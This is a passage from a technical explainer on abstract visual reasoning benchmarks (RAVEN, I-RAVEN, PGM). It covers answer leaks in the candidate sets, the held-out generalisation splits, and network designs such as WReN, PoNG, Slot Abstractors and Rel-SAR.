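4. Choose a third attribute and a new value, such as small for size. Keep all four and add a small copy of each, which makes eight.

The result is four squares and four circles, four black figures and four grey ones, and four large figures and four small ones, so every vote is a tie. The right answer does not stand out in any other way either, because each candidate differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two attributes, and from one in all three.

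The effect of the repair varied widely between networks. The scores below come from Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey and are for networks trained separately on each dataset.

| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Context-blind ResNet | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| Context-blind CoPINet | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| WReN | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| SCL | 91.6% | 95.0% |

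CoPINet's score fell by about half, to 46.1%. That is still far above guessing, so it can learn something from the context panels when the candidates alone don't reveal the answer. SCL could never use the vote among candidates, so the repair didn't remove a shortcut it had relied on.

SCL and WReN scored higher on I-RAVEN, and the new candidates may explain why. Suppose a solver has worked out the rules for shape and shade but not the rule for size. In the RAVEN example, three candidates have the right shape and shade, so a guess among them succeeds one time in three. In the balanced set, only two candidates do, so a guess succeeds half the time. I-RAVEN is therefore easier for a solver that has worked out only some of the rules and does not use the vote. The students might also have done better with the new candidates, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing SCL's 95.0% with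 their 84.4%.

### Clues that remain in other datasets

Context-blind CoPINet scored 14.2% on I-RAVEN, slightly more than luck would normally produce over 14,000 puzzles, so the candidates may still contain a faint clue. For example, some values could be right more often than others across the whole dataset, even though the candidates are balanced within each puzzle. By the formula above, such a clue would reveal about 2% of the answers.

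RAVEN-FAIR, a repair by another team, also keeps the original grids and changes the candidates. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that a context-blind ResNet scores 17.2% on it, about what it would score if it identified 5% of the answers and guessed the rest from the eight candidates. They recommend I-RAVEN for this reason.

PGM has a larger leak. When Barrett and colleagues released the dataset, they reported that a context-blind ResNet scored 22.4% on its ordinary split. A model could reach this score by finding the answer to about 11% of puzzles and guessing on the rest, or by narrowing every puzzle down to four or five candidates and then guessing. Among puzzles with a single rule, the ResNet did best on the OR relation, at 30.1%, and worst on progressions, at 15.7%. It may have done best on OR because the third panel in an OR row contains everything in the first two, so the right answer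 may tend to look crowded. Mitchell notes that the PGM paper doesn't explain how the candidates were generated, which makes the source of the leak hard to trace.

These figures are a better baseline than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A simple image-processing network that received the whole puzzle scored 33.0% on PGM. This is about 20 points above guessing but only about 11 above the context-blind model, so much of the network's apparent success could have come from the candidate answers alone. Jahrens and Martinetz reported 98.0%, which is much too high to be explained by the clue that the context-blind ResNet found.

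Some leakage is hard to avoid when the wrong answers are near misses, because near misses share features with the right answer. In the three-squares puzzle from the explanation of Raven's rules, the candidates are one, two or three squares, one, two or three circles, and two or three triangles. Two and three are the most common numbers, and squares and circles are the most common shapes. A solver who had never seen the grid could therefore narrow the eight candidates to four and have a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Asking the solver to produce the answer avoids this problem.

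### What a high context-blind score does not prove

A network that could take a shortcut may still learn to use the whole puzzle. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, showed this with a language task in which a network reads one sentence as context and decides whether a second sentence is true, false or undetermined. In the dataset they used, the wording of the second sentence often reveals the answer. A model that read only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that read both.

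The researchers then chose examples that a simpler model had answered correctly, most of which might have been answerable from the second sentence alone. They rewrote the context so that a different answer became correct and left the second sentence unchanged. In one example, the second sentence said that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original context put her in a green field, and the new one put her in the Sahara. A network that ignored the context would have given its old answer, which was now wrong. In five of the six types of change, the full model was right on 76% to 90% of the rewritten examples. In the sixth, where an undetermined sentence became true, it was right on only 42%. The full model had learned to use the context much of the time, even though the training data often made this unnecessary.

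The same method would work on RAVEN. Researchers could keep the eight candidates and change the grid so that a different candidate is correct. A network that relied on the vote would not change its answer. The evidence against CoPINet is less direct, but its score without the puzzle and its lower score on I-RAVEN suggest that it relied heavily on the vote.

### What a low context-blind score leaves open

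A score near 12.5% shows only that one network, trained in one way, found no clue in the candidates. RAVEN's candidates almost always reveal the answer, yet SCL scored 12.2% without the context panels, so a check using only SCL would have missed this flaw. The score also depends on training. When Barrett and colleagues trained their context-blind ResNet to name the rules as well as choose an answer, its score on PGM's ordinary split fell from 22.4% to 13.5% on the same candidates. A convincing check would therefore use several networks, including at least one that can compare the candidates.

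Even the best context-blind model cannot detect a clue that depends on the candidates and the puzzle together. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial language dataset. They added one code word to each of two sentences, and the pair determined the answer. For example, A in the first sentence and B in the second meant "true", while A with F and C with B both meant "false". Neither code word alone indicated the answer, so a model given only one sentence could do no better than chance. A model given both could get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

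A weaker effect of the same kind appeared in real data. A model that read only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence, which looks useless to a person, raised its accuracy to 74.6%.

Raven-style puzzles contain regularities of this kind too. In the three-squares puzzle, three of the eight context panels show circles, three show triangles and only two show squares. Three panels hold one figure, three hold two figures and only two hold three figures. A solver could get the answer by choosing the shape and the number that appear in only two panels, without using the grid's rows or the increase in number.

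A slightly more general version is to choose the value whose count is not a multiple of three. This always works for two of RAVEN's four kinds of rule, the one that keeps an attribute constant within each row and the one that distributes the same three values across each row. It works for a progression only if every row has the same values. If the first row is 1, 2, 3, the second is 2, 3, 4, and the third is 3, 4 and a gap, the answer is 5, which appears nowhere in the grid.

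A network that relied partly on such counts would still pass the context-blind check, because the counts come from the context panels. Such a network would not have learned what "increasing" means, even if it solved many of the puzzles in which something increases. Counting is arguably a modest abstraction, though, since it works for any shape or shade.

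## Testing on rules and values left out of training

The context-blind check can detect a network that ignores the context panels, but it reveals little about a network that uses them. Such a network might have learned "increasing" as one general idea, or a separate routine for each attribute that increased in its training puzzles. Either way, it would get the same score on an in-distribution test. To tell the two apart, researchers can leave some rules or values out of the training puzzles and put them in the test.

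Each of PGM's eight splits is a complete dataset with 1.2 million training puzzles, and researchers train a network from scratch on each one. Only the test puzzles contain what training left out. The validation puzzles follow the same restrictions as the training puzzles, so the validation score measures how well the network does on familiar material.

### What each split withholds

In the ordinary split, which Barrett and colleagues call neutral, any of PGM's 29 triples of relation, object and attribute can occur in both training and test puzzles. A network might train on thousands of puzzles in which the number of shapes goes up, then be tested on more such puzzles with different shapes. Success shows that the network can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind.

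The interpolation and extrapolation splits each withhold half of the ten possible values of shade and size, numbered here from 1 to 10, from training. In the interpolation split, the training puzzles use every second value and the test puzzles use the values in between, so a training row might go 2, 4, 6 and a test row 3, 5, 7. In the extrapolation split, the training puzzles use the lower half of the range and the test puzzles the upper half, so a network trained on rows such as 1, 2, 3 has to complete a row that begins 7, 8. Every puzzle in these two splits has a rule for shade or size, so a network cannot avoid the new values in testing. Success at interpolation would show that a learned rule does not depend on the exact values in training, while extrapolation tests whether it also works outside their range.

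The triple-pairs split keeps all 29 triples in training but withholds some pairs of them. Every puzzle has at least two rules. The 29 triples make 406 pairs, and the generator forbids six of these because they would put separate rules on the number and the position of the shapes, which depend on each other. Of the remaining 400 pairs, 360 occur in training and 40 only in the test. Suppose one of the 40 combines a progression in the number of shapes with OR on the type of line. The network trains on puzzles where the number of shapes goes up, and on others where the third panel has every type of line found in the first two, but never on a puzzle with both rules. Solving such puzzles in the test would show that it had learned the two rules separately and could combine them.

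The attribute-pairs split applies the same idea to pairs of attributes. Of the 20 workable pairs, such as shape size with line type, four never have rules in the same training puzzle, whatever the relations are. Success would show that a network can handle rules for two attributes together after learning about each in other combinations.

The triples split withholds seven of the 29 triples from training. The seven cover every attribute, apparently with shape colour and line colour counted separately. If one of them is a progression in shape size, the training puzzles still include progressions in number and shade, as well as other relations on size, so only the combination is new. Solving puzzles that use the withheld triple would be good evidence that the network had learned "progression" as a concept it could apply to another attribute.

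The last two splits withhold all rules for one attribute of one kind of object. In the shape-colour split, no training puzzle has a rule for the shade of the shapes, which removes five triples. In the line-type split, no training puzzle has a rule for the type of line, which removes four. Every test puzzle has at least one of the withheld rules. For example, a network might train on puzzles that apply XOR to the shade of lines, where the third panel has a shade only if exactly one of the first two panels has it. The test would then apply XOR to the shade of shapes. Success would show that the network could extend a known rule to an attribute that no rule had used in training.

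### WReN's results

Barrett and colleagues tried several standard networks on the ordinary split, and the best of them, a ResNet, scored 42.0%. Their own design, the Wild Relation Network or WReN, scored 62.6%. They named it after Mary Wild, Raven's wife, who contributed to the development of the matrices. WReN compares panels two at a time and adds up the comparisons. In symbols, the score of candidate *k* is

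*s*ₖ = *f*(Σ *g*(*y*, *z*))

where *y* and *z* are any two of the nine panels in the completed grid, *g* compares them and *f* converts the total into a score. A ResNet that also scored one candidate at a time reached only 48.0%, so the comparisons between pairs probably explain much of WReN's advantage.

Two calculations help in reading its scores on the other splits. The gap is the validation accuracy minus the test accuracy, in percentage points. The chance-corrected score rescales an accuracy *A* so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

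corrected score = (*A* − 0.125) / 0.875

On the extrapolation split, WReN scored 69.3% in validation and 17.2% in the test, a gap of 52.1 points. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of answers that can be found from the candidates alone corrects these scores for guessing. The corrected test score is (0.172 − 0.125) / 0.875, or about 0.05, compared with 0.65 for validation.

| Split | Validation | Test | Gap | Test, corrected for chance | Context-blind ResNet, test |
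|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 62.6% | 0.4 | 57% | 22.4% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% | 14.6 | 59% | 18.4% |
| Attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 19.5 | 17% | 12.7% |
| Triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 22.0 | 34% | 15.0% |
| Triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 44.4 | 7% | 11.6% |
| Line type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 45.1 | 2% | 14.4% |
| Shape colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 46.6 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% | 52.1 | 5% | 14.1% |

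WReN did fairly well on values between those it had trained on, and had partial success with new combinations of familiar triples. It did little better than chance when a triple, an attribute or a range of values was new. On the line-type and shape-colour splits, it scored the same as the context-blind ResNet.

The gap between validation and test scores can mislead on its own, because a low validation score can't fall as far. WReN's gap was smaller on attribute pairs than on triple pairs. But its corrected test score was 57% of its corrected validation score on triple pairs, only 43% on attribute pairs, and 8% on the extrapolation split.

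### Distracting features and naming the rules

Most of these results come from puzzles with distracting features. In one of Barrett and colleagues' examples, the only rule is that the same set of shades appears on the shapes in every row. The number and type of shapes vary at random, as do the shade and type of the lines behind them. Removing such distractions raised WReN's test score on the ordinary split from 62.6% to 78.3%, so a good part of the difficulty is finding out which attributes matter.

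Puzzles also got harder with each additional rule, up to three. With distractions present, WReN solved 68.5% of puzzles with one rule, 51.1% of those with two, 44.5% of those with three and 48.4% of those with four. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the fourth rule helps because it gives more evidence for the right answer.

The team then trained WReN to name the rules as well as choose an answer. They gave it 12 extra yes-or-no outputs, one for each of the two kinds of object, five attributes and five relations. The training procedure minimised a combined loss:

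total loss = answer loss + 10 × naming loss

The names don't specify which relation applies to which attribute. XOR on shape size with OR on line type has the same names as OR on shape size with XOR on line type, so a network can name everything correctly without matching relations to attributes. The extra training still raised WReN's score from 62.6% to 76.9% on the ordinary split, from 41.9% to 56.3% on triple pairs, and from 27.2% to 51.7% on attribute pairs. Barrett and colleagues think that expressing the rules in separate symbols made it easier for the network to recombine what it had learned.

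Training the network to name the rules as well barely changed its test accuracy on the harder splits. Accuracy on withheld triples rose from 19.0% to 20.1%. On the extrapolation split, validation accuracy rose from 69.3% to 93.6% while test accuracy fell from 17.2% to 15.5%, so the extra training helped only within the range of values seen in training.

Whether WReN names the rules correctly also helps predict whether it will choose the right answer. It chose correctly for 87.4% of the puzzles in which it named everything correctly, and for 34.8% of the others. This does not prove that naming the rules led it to the answer, since WReN would be more likely to succeed at both tasks on an easy puzzle.

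### How the ordinary score misleads

Jahrens and Martinetz extended WReN with further rounds of comparison between panels. Their Multi-Layer Relation Network (MLRN) has the highest score on the ordinary split in the 2022 survey, at 98.0%, but it scored 57.8% on interpolation and 14.9% on extrapolation. WReN scored 35 points lower on the ordinary split and slightly higher on the other two. MLRN's extrapolation score is less than one point above the context-blind ResNet's 14.1%.

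This comparison is a little unfair to MLRN, because Jahrens and Martinetz chose its training settings to suit the ordinary split and leave open whether other settings would have worked better on the other splits. Settings can make a large difference. On the ordinary split, they raised the score of a network of WReN's type from 62.6% to 82.3% just by changing the method of preventing overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). A low test score may therefore reflect how researchers trained a network as well as what its design can learn.

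The contrast is even sharper for SCL, the network that did so well on I-RAVEN. According to the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, one version scored 96.9% in validation on the shape-colour split but 12.7% in the test. Another version, also trained to name the rules, scored 99.1% in validation on the extrapolation split but 19.8% in the test.

Most researchers have not looked for such failures. Of the 32 methods in the survey's comparison, only nine had results for all eight splits, and these nine were variants of four networks. Eight other methods had results for at least one split besides the ordinary one, and the remaining 15 had results only for the ordinary split. Małkiński and Mańdziuk attribute this partly to the size of the dataset. MLRN took 27 hours to train on four graphics cards, and at that rate training a network on all eight splits would take nine days. They still think researchers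 should compare networks on all eight splits, as PGM's designers intended. Among the nine methods with complete results, the highest average test score was 47.3%.

### Held-out attributes in I-RAVEN

PGM's size led many researchers to prefer RAVEN and I-RAVEN, which have no splits that withhold rules. *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2024) added such splits in ten new versions of I-RAVEN, each with 70,000 puzzles. In the colour version, shade stays constant across each row of every training puzzle. In the test puzzles, it follows one of I-RAVEN's other three rules: a progression, an arithmetic rule (the third panel's value is the sum or difference of the first two) or a distribution of three values. Other attributes can follow any rule in both training and test. The position, size and type versions work the same way, with number included under position.

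Three more versions withhold two attributes at once. The last three test colour again, but in training colour follows one of the other rules instead of the constant rule. For example, colour may follow only progressions in training and any rule except progression in the test.

The researchers tested 13 existing networks. SCL's results are typical of the better networks. When the researchers withheld size from training, SCL scored 94.0% in validation and 65.6% in the test. It scored 95.9% and 49.5% when they withheld type, and 96.4% and 32.0% when they withheld both colour and type.

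The average score makes the position version look easier than it is. In four of the seven spatial arrangements, each component of a panel contains a single shape in a fixed place, so a new rule for position changes nothing. SCL averaged 76.7%, but it scored above 93% in those four arrangements and 43% to 60% in the three where shapes can move.

### PoNG

*Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) then introduced PoNG (Pathways of Normalized Group Convolution), a network designed to do better when the test differs from training. Like WReN, PoNG converts each panel into a list of numbers and scores one candidate at a time. It processes the nine panels along four parallel pathways and adds the results. Two pathways work on all nine panels together, the third processes each row separately with the same weights, and the fourth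 does the same for each pair of rows. Sharing weights this way encourages the network to treat every row alike.

The row pathways also normalise their results, which means they subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation:

normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

A simplified example shows why this might help. The sizes 1, 2 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sizes 7, 8 and 9 give the same three numbers. A network that had learned to recognise this pattern in small figures could then recognise it in large ones. PoNG applies the step to features it has learned, which may not correspond neatly to sizes or shades.

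PoNG also learns to name the rules. Its test scores on PGM are below, along with those of a WReN version that learns to name the rules and those of DRNet, a 2024 network with about eight times as many weights as PoNG.

| PGM split | WReN with rule-naming | DRNet | PoNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Interpolation | 67.4% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| Attribute pairs | 51.7% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
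| Triple pairs | 56.3% | 78.1% | 97.7% |
| Triples | 20.1% | 48.8% | 46.1% |
| Line type | 16.4% | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| Shape colour | 13.0% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| Extrapolation | 15.5% | 22.2% | 19.9% |

Since 2018, networks have almost solved the splits that test new combinations of familiar triples. They have also made substantial progress on triples that never occur in training. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) points out that a test puzzle in the triples split can also contain familiar triples, which may help a network find the answer and may account for some of the 46.1%.

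There has been almost no progress on shape colour and little on extrapolation. PoNG's normalisation evidently did not solve extrapolation, possibly because it comes after the step that converts each panel into numbers, and that step may already have handled the unfamiliar shades and sizes badly. A network that first separates each picture into objects reached 39.3% on extrapolation, the best score in the 2025 comparison. In November 2026, *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci) still described the fall to near chance on these splits as a central problem for the field.

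PoNG made clearer gains on the new versions of I-RAVEN, where it beat all 13 earlier networks on nine of the ten.

| What training withholds | Best earlier network | PoNG |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary I-RAVEN) | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| Colour | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Position | 77.5% | 79.3% |
| Size | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Type | 49.5% | 59.4% |
| Colour and size | 40.8% | 44.7% |
| Colour and type | 32.0% | 34.3% |
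| Size and type | 33.5% | 32.1% |
| Colour rules other than progression | 75.6% | 81.4% |
| Colour rules other than arithmetic | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Colour rules other than distribution of three | 65.7% | 81.3% |

Normalisation accounts for some of this. Without it, PoNG's score fell by 4.9 points when colour was the missing attribute and by 6.9 points when size was, but rose by one point for position. Removing rule-naming lowered the score more, from 59.4% to 49.0% in the type version and from 95.9% to 79.7% on ordinary I-RAVEN.

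Guessing among all the candidates is a poor baseline for these scores, because a network can rule out some wrong answers using the attributes that training did not restrict. With I-RAVEN's balanced candidates, a solver that works out everything except the withheld attribute may have two candidates left, and guessing between them will be right half the time. If training withholds two attributes, four candidates may remain, and guessing will be right a quarter of the time. These figures may be too low, since the wrong answers in some puzzles might not vary the withheld attribute.

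PoNG's scores of 59.4% for type and 34.3% for colour and type look modest against baselines of 50% and 25%. Its 80.3% for colour is more impressive. The researchers' examples of errors fit this account. They show puzzles that PoNG solved and a version without normalisation did not. In each, the wrong choice differed from the right answer only in the withheld attribute.

### How to read a failure

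A low score on one of these tests shows that something did not carry over from training, but it can have several causes. One is that the network fails to register unfamiliar values. Barrett and colleagues favour this explanation for the extrapolation split, because its puzzles have the same abstract structure as the interpolation puzzles, which WReN handled much better. WReN's vision was weak even on the ordinary split, where it solved 80.1% of single-rule puzzles about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about size. Jahrens and Martinetz found a similar weakness with shade in an early version of MLRN, whose score on single-rule colour puzzles rose from 71.8% to 93.8% when they represented each pixel's shade by 20 numbers instead of one. If a network has trouble comparing familiar shades, its failure with unfamiliar ones is weak evidence about whether it has learned the rules.

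Researchers can take vision out of the task by describing the panels in symbols. Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, converted I-RAVEN's panels into lists of numbers that stand for type, size, shade and angle, then trained a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) to produce the missing panel's list. After Li removed every training puzzle with a progression, the transformer chose the right answer in 92.6% of puzzles with familiar rules and 47.0% of puzzles with a progression. When Li also removed the arithmetic rule, the scores were 93.4% for familiar rules and 31.5% for missing ones. Two networks that worked from pictures did worse in all these conditions. Poor vision therefore cannot explain every failure. Li withheld only rules, so the study does not test whether the networks can extrapolate to unseen values.

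Li's test is also harder than any of PGM's in one respect. PGM never withholds a relation completely, so a network always has some training in progressions. In Li's experiment, the transformer had no training on rows whose values increase by steps, and had to work out the pattern from two complete rows. This is closer to what people have to do on Raven's test. In the simplest spatial arrangement, 96.9% of the individual numbers the transformer produced were correct, but it chose the right candidate only 45.3% of the time, because the candidates often differ in just one or two numbers.

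Training can also teach a network to ignore the attribute it will be tested on. In the shape-colour split, the shade of the shapes in a training puzzle either stays fixed or varies at random. Shade never helps to identify the answer, so a network that ignores it will have a lower loss. A score of 12.5% after 1.2 million of these puzzles may show that the network has thoroughly learned to ignore shade. Barrett and colleagues expect, plausibly, that anyone who had mastered XOR for line colours could readily use it for shape colours too, but that person would not have worked through a million puzzles in which shape colour was irrelevant. The new versions of I-RAVEN have a similar problem, since training on the colour version encourages a network to treat shades as constant.

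The test puzzles may also be harder than the validation puzzles, so Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores between splits. The shape-colour split, for example, removes a difficult kind of puzzle from training and validation and puts it in every test puzzle, so even a network that generalised perfectly would score lower on the test than in validation. SCL's validation score was 96.9% on this split, compared with 86.2% on the ordinary split. The interpolation and extrapolation splits also have easier training puzzles, because shade and size have only half as many values.

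A good control would be to train a second network on the ordinary split and test it on the same puzzles. The difference between the two networks' scores would then come from what the first one's training left out. The published scores allow a rough version of this comparison. MLRN solved 96.7% of single-rule colour puzzles on the ordinary split, so a network can learn to solve such puzzles when they occur in training, and difficulty alone cannot explain scores at chance when they do not.

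To compare networks with people, Shang and colleagues designed a simpler task. A solver sees one row that follows a rule, then chooses which of two other rows follows the same rule. Each of the 40 rules applies one relation to one attribute. The researchers trained networks to classify rows by 35 of these rules and tested them on pairs of the other five. The network chose the row whose internal representation, the list of numbers it computed for the row, was closer to the example row's.

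On the puzzles that people also attempted, SCL was wrong 26.8% of the time and the 25 people, recruited online, were wrong 27.0%. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so neither did especially well. The people also took longer on the rules that were harder for SCL (a rank correlation of 0.90). SCL therefore does not always do worse than people on withheld rules, at least when there are only two options. The people had no training on the task, but they had probably come across similar rules in everyday life. The researchers would like to repeat the comparison with relations that people are unlikely to know.

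### Whether networks learn abstract principles

Barrett and colleagues concluded that neural networks can learn to infer and apply abstract principles, "with important caveats". This was reasonable, because WReN had to detect progressions and logical relations in raw pixels and could partly recombine them in ways that never occurred in training. A network that had memorised each combination of rules as a separate type of puzzle could not have done this. PoNG later solved 97.7% of puzzles that used pairs of triples withheld from training, which strengthens the argument considerably.

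The principles these networks learned remain tied to particular attributes and ranges of values. A person who understands "increasing" does not usually need separate training for dark shapes and light ones. PoNG scored 46.1% on withheld triples, which suggests that some of its rules can extend to a new attribute, but its 12.6% on shape colour shows that this depends heavily on what else was in the training puzzles. Barrett and colleagues note that people's abstractions have limits too, since someone who has learned to apply XOR perfectly to colours might not be sure what applying it to sizes would mean.

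## How much of the reasoning was built in by the designers

Most of the networks that failed on unseen shades and sizes had to learn in training that a panel contains objects and that a rule concerns how those objects compare. Some researchers have built that structure into their networks, and several of these networks do much better on values or combinations that training left out. These results are the best reply so far to doubts about whether neural networks can abstract. But a designer who builds in part of the solution has done part of the abstracting, so each score has to be read alongside what the designers supplied.

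### The relational bottleneck

The idea behind many of these designs comes from psychology. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that passes only the relations between items from the part of a system that perceives to the part that reasons. The reasoning part never receives the items themselves, so the rules it learns cannot depend on what the items are.

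A common way to compare two items is the inner product. The network represents each item as a list of numbers, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. Suppose it represents a dog as (1, 0), a cat as (0, 1), a plane as (0.6, 0.8) and a car as (−0.8, 0.6). Comparing the items in three rows gives these results:

| Row | First and second | First and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
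| dog, cat, dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plane, car, plane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog, cat, cat | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows share the pattern ABA, and the reasoning part receives the same three numbers for both. If it learned the pattern from animals, it can recognise the same pattern in vehicles with no further training. Webb and colleagues report that one network with this kind of bottleneck learned relational patterns from as few as four examples. It also worked when trained on only five of 100 possible objects and tested on the other 95, a test that all the standard networks in the comparison failed.

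Rules about size and shade are harder because they involve degrees. If a network represents sizes as plain numbers, the three products for a row of sizes 1, 2, 3 are 2, 3 and 6, while those for 7, 8, 9 are 56, 63 and 72. The common pattern has disappeared. Suppose instead that the network represents each size as an arrow of length one, and turns the arrow by 10 degrees for each step up in size. The inner product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, so both rows now give 0.985, 0.940 and 0.985. (A shrinking row gives the same numbers. Webb and colleagues note that representing the first and second items differently allows a comparison to register direction.)

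For a bottleneck to make a rule about sizes apply to any sizes, the comparison must depend on the difference between them. Either the designers choose a representation that makes the comparison work this way, or the network has to learn one that also works for sizes it has never processed.

### Slot Abstractors: comparing objects

*Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) combines a relational bottleneck with a method for finding objects and applies the resulting network to PGM puzzles.

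1. It puts one candidate answer in the empty cell and converts each of the nine panels into a map of visual features.
2. In each panel, 16 "slots" divide the picture among them over three rounds, until each slot covers roughly one object.
3. For each slot, the network records appearance and position as two separate lists of numbers.
4. It compares the appearances of all 144 slots and uses the results only as weights for mixing information about positions.
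5. It repeats this through 24 layers, with eight sets of comparisons side by side in each, so that later layers can compare one relation with another.
6. It averages the results and converts them into a score for the candidate.

The fourth step contains the bottleneck. Leaving out some learned weights, it is

new information for slot *i* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × (old information for slot *j*)

where the sum runs over all slots *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ comes from the inner product of the two slots' appearances. The old information starts out as position alone. A dark triangle can therefore affect the score only through how closely it matches other objects.

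Mondal and colleagues built into their network the assumptions that a picture consists of objects, that an object's appearance is separate from its position, and that comparisons matter more than appearances. They did not give it a list of attributes or rules, and it learned the task only from the correct answers. It trained on the usual 1.2 million puzzles for each split. The table compares it with PredRNet, the strongest earlier network, which was also trained without rule labels.

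| PGM split | PredRNet | Slot Abstractor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 91.5% |
| Interpolation | 70.5% | 91.6% |
| Attribute pairs | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Triple pairs | 67.8% | 78.3% |
| Triples | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Line type | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| Shape colour | 13.1% | 14.3% |
| Extrapolation | 19.7% | 39.3% |

The gains are mostly those one would expect from a bottleneck. The Slot Abstractor lost no accuracy on values that fell between its training values, and it doubled the earlier score on values outside their range. But it was hardly better than WReN at applying a known relation to an attribute that had never followed it in training, scoring 20.4% on withheld triples compared with WReN's 19.0% in 2018.

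Some of the extrapolation gain may come from pre-training. Before training on the puzzles, Mondal and colleagues trained the object-finding part to reconstruct panels from PGM's ordinary split, which has the full range of shades and sizes. That part had already processed the values that the extrapolation split withholds, although without any rules to learn. They defend this by arguing that people don't learn to see from scratch for each new task. Pre-training is probably not the whole explanation, because STSN, a network with pre-trained slots but no bottleneck, scored only 20.4% on extrapolation. But STSN kept adjusting its slots while it learned the puzzles, so the lack of a bottleneck wasn't the only difference between the two networks.

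A simpler experiment better isolates the bottleneck's effect. The researchers made small puzzles from 100 written characters, trained the network on five of them and tested it on the other 95. One kind of puzzle used the distribution-of-three rule, with four answer options and 360 training examples. The Slot Abstractor scored 95.2% on these puzzles, but only 43.9% when the researchers replaced the bottleneck with a standard mechanism that passes along information about appearance.

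### Rel-SAR: attributes as vectors and rules as sums

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built much more of the reasoning into Rel-SAR, the system they describe in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*. A vector-symbolic system represents each symbol as a long list of numbers (a vector) and combines symbols by arithmetic on the lists. In Rel-SAR, each list has 3,000 entries, which can be thought of as angles.

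The system represents a number as 3,000 randomly chosen angles, each multiplied by that number. It adds two numbers by adding their corresponding angles. If one of the random angles is 20 degrees, 2 becomes 40 degrees and 3 becomes 60 degrees, which add up to 100 degrees, the angle for 5. This resembles the turning arrow above, except that the designers chose the representation, so the network did not have to discover it.

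Rel-SAR solves a puzzle in four steps.

1. An image network converts each panel into one vector with a fixed format, which has a place for the type, size and shade of the shape at each position, and for whether there is a shape there at all.
2. The system unpacks this vector and matches each attribute against a list of possible values.
3. For each attribute, a second network examines the context panels and predicts which multipliers will make a weighted sum of the values come out the same in every row.
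4. The system solves that sum for the missing panel and chooses the candidate closest to the result.

The designers worked out in advance which sums correspond to RAVEN's rules. With *x*, *y* and *z* for the values in a row's three panels, they are:

| Rule | Sum that stays the same | Example of complete rows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | *y* − *x* = 0 | 3, 3, 3 and 5, 5, 5 |
| Progression | *y* − *x* = a fixed step | 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 |
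| Arithmetic (addition) | *z* − *x* − *y* = 0 | 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 5 |
| Distribution of three | *x* + *y* + *z* = a fixed total | 1, 2, 4 and 2, 4, 1 |

In the last example, each row adds up to 7. If the third row begins 4, 1, the missing value must be 2.

During training, the main version also received the correct multipliers for each puzzle, taken from RAVEN's rule labels. It still had to learn to recognise the attributes in a picture and choose the right sum. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty learning useful representations of the attributes without the rule labels.

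Rel-SAR scored 98.0% on I-RAVEN after training on 42,000 puzzles. To test generalisation, the researchers removed one pairing of rule and attribute from training, such as progression in size, and tested only on that pairing. They used puzzles with a single shape in each panel and gave the system the true attribute values, so it did not have to read them from pictures. Rel-SAR scored between 97.9% and 100% on every pairing that involved type or size. For shade, it scored 96.8% on the constant rule, 89.5% on progression, 86.4% on arithmetic and 70.7% on distribution of three.

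These results are far better than any network's on PGM's withheld triples, although a task without pictures is much easier. The system is weaker on shade, which has ten values, compared with five for type and six for size. The researchers suspect that the network that predicts the multipliers cannot carry a rule from a narrow range to a wider one. The built-in arithmetic works for any value, so the learned part is failing to generalise. Two related vector-symbolic systems scored at least 98.8% on all four shade tests, which shows that the difficulty is not in the puzzles.

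The picture-reading part had more trouble with new material. In one test, it identified only 13.9% of panels whose combinations of type and size were missing from its training.

### SLOT-DWN: logical rules over detected objects

Eren and colleagues took a different approach in November 2026. Their network, SLOT-DWN, learns logical functions but has no list of attributes or rules.

1. Pre-trained slots find the nine shapes in a completed matrix, and the system sorts them from top left to bottom right.
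2. It converts each shape into 320 yes-or-no digits, which record whether each of 64 visual features exceeds each of five thresholds.
3. It compares every pair of shapes digit by digit. Each comparison uses a small table with four entries, one for each combination of two digits.
4. Further tables combine these results, and the number of ones in the final output is the candidate's score.

Training fills in the tables. A table that gives 1 for the pairs 00 and 11, and 0 for 01 and 10, represents the relation "same". The bottleneck is less restrictive than in the dog-and-cat example, because a table could also copy the digit from one of the shapes.

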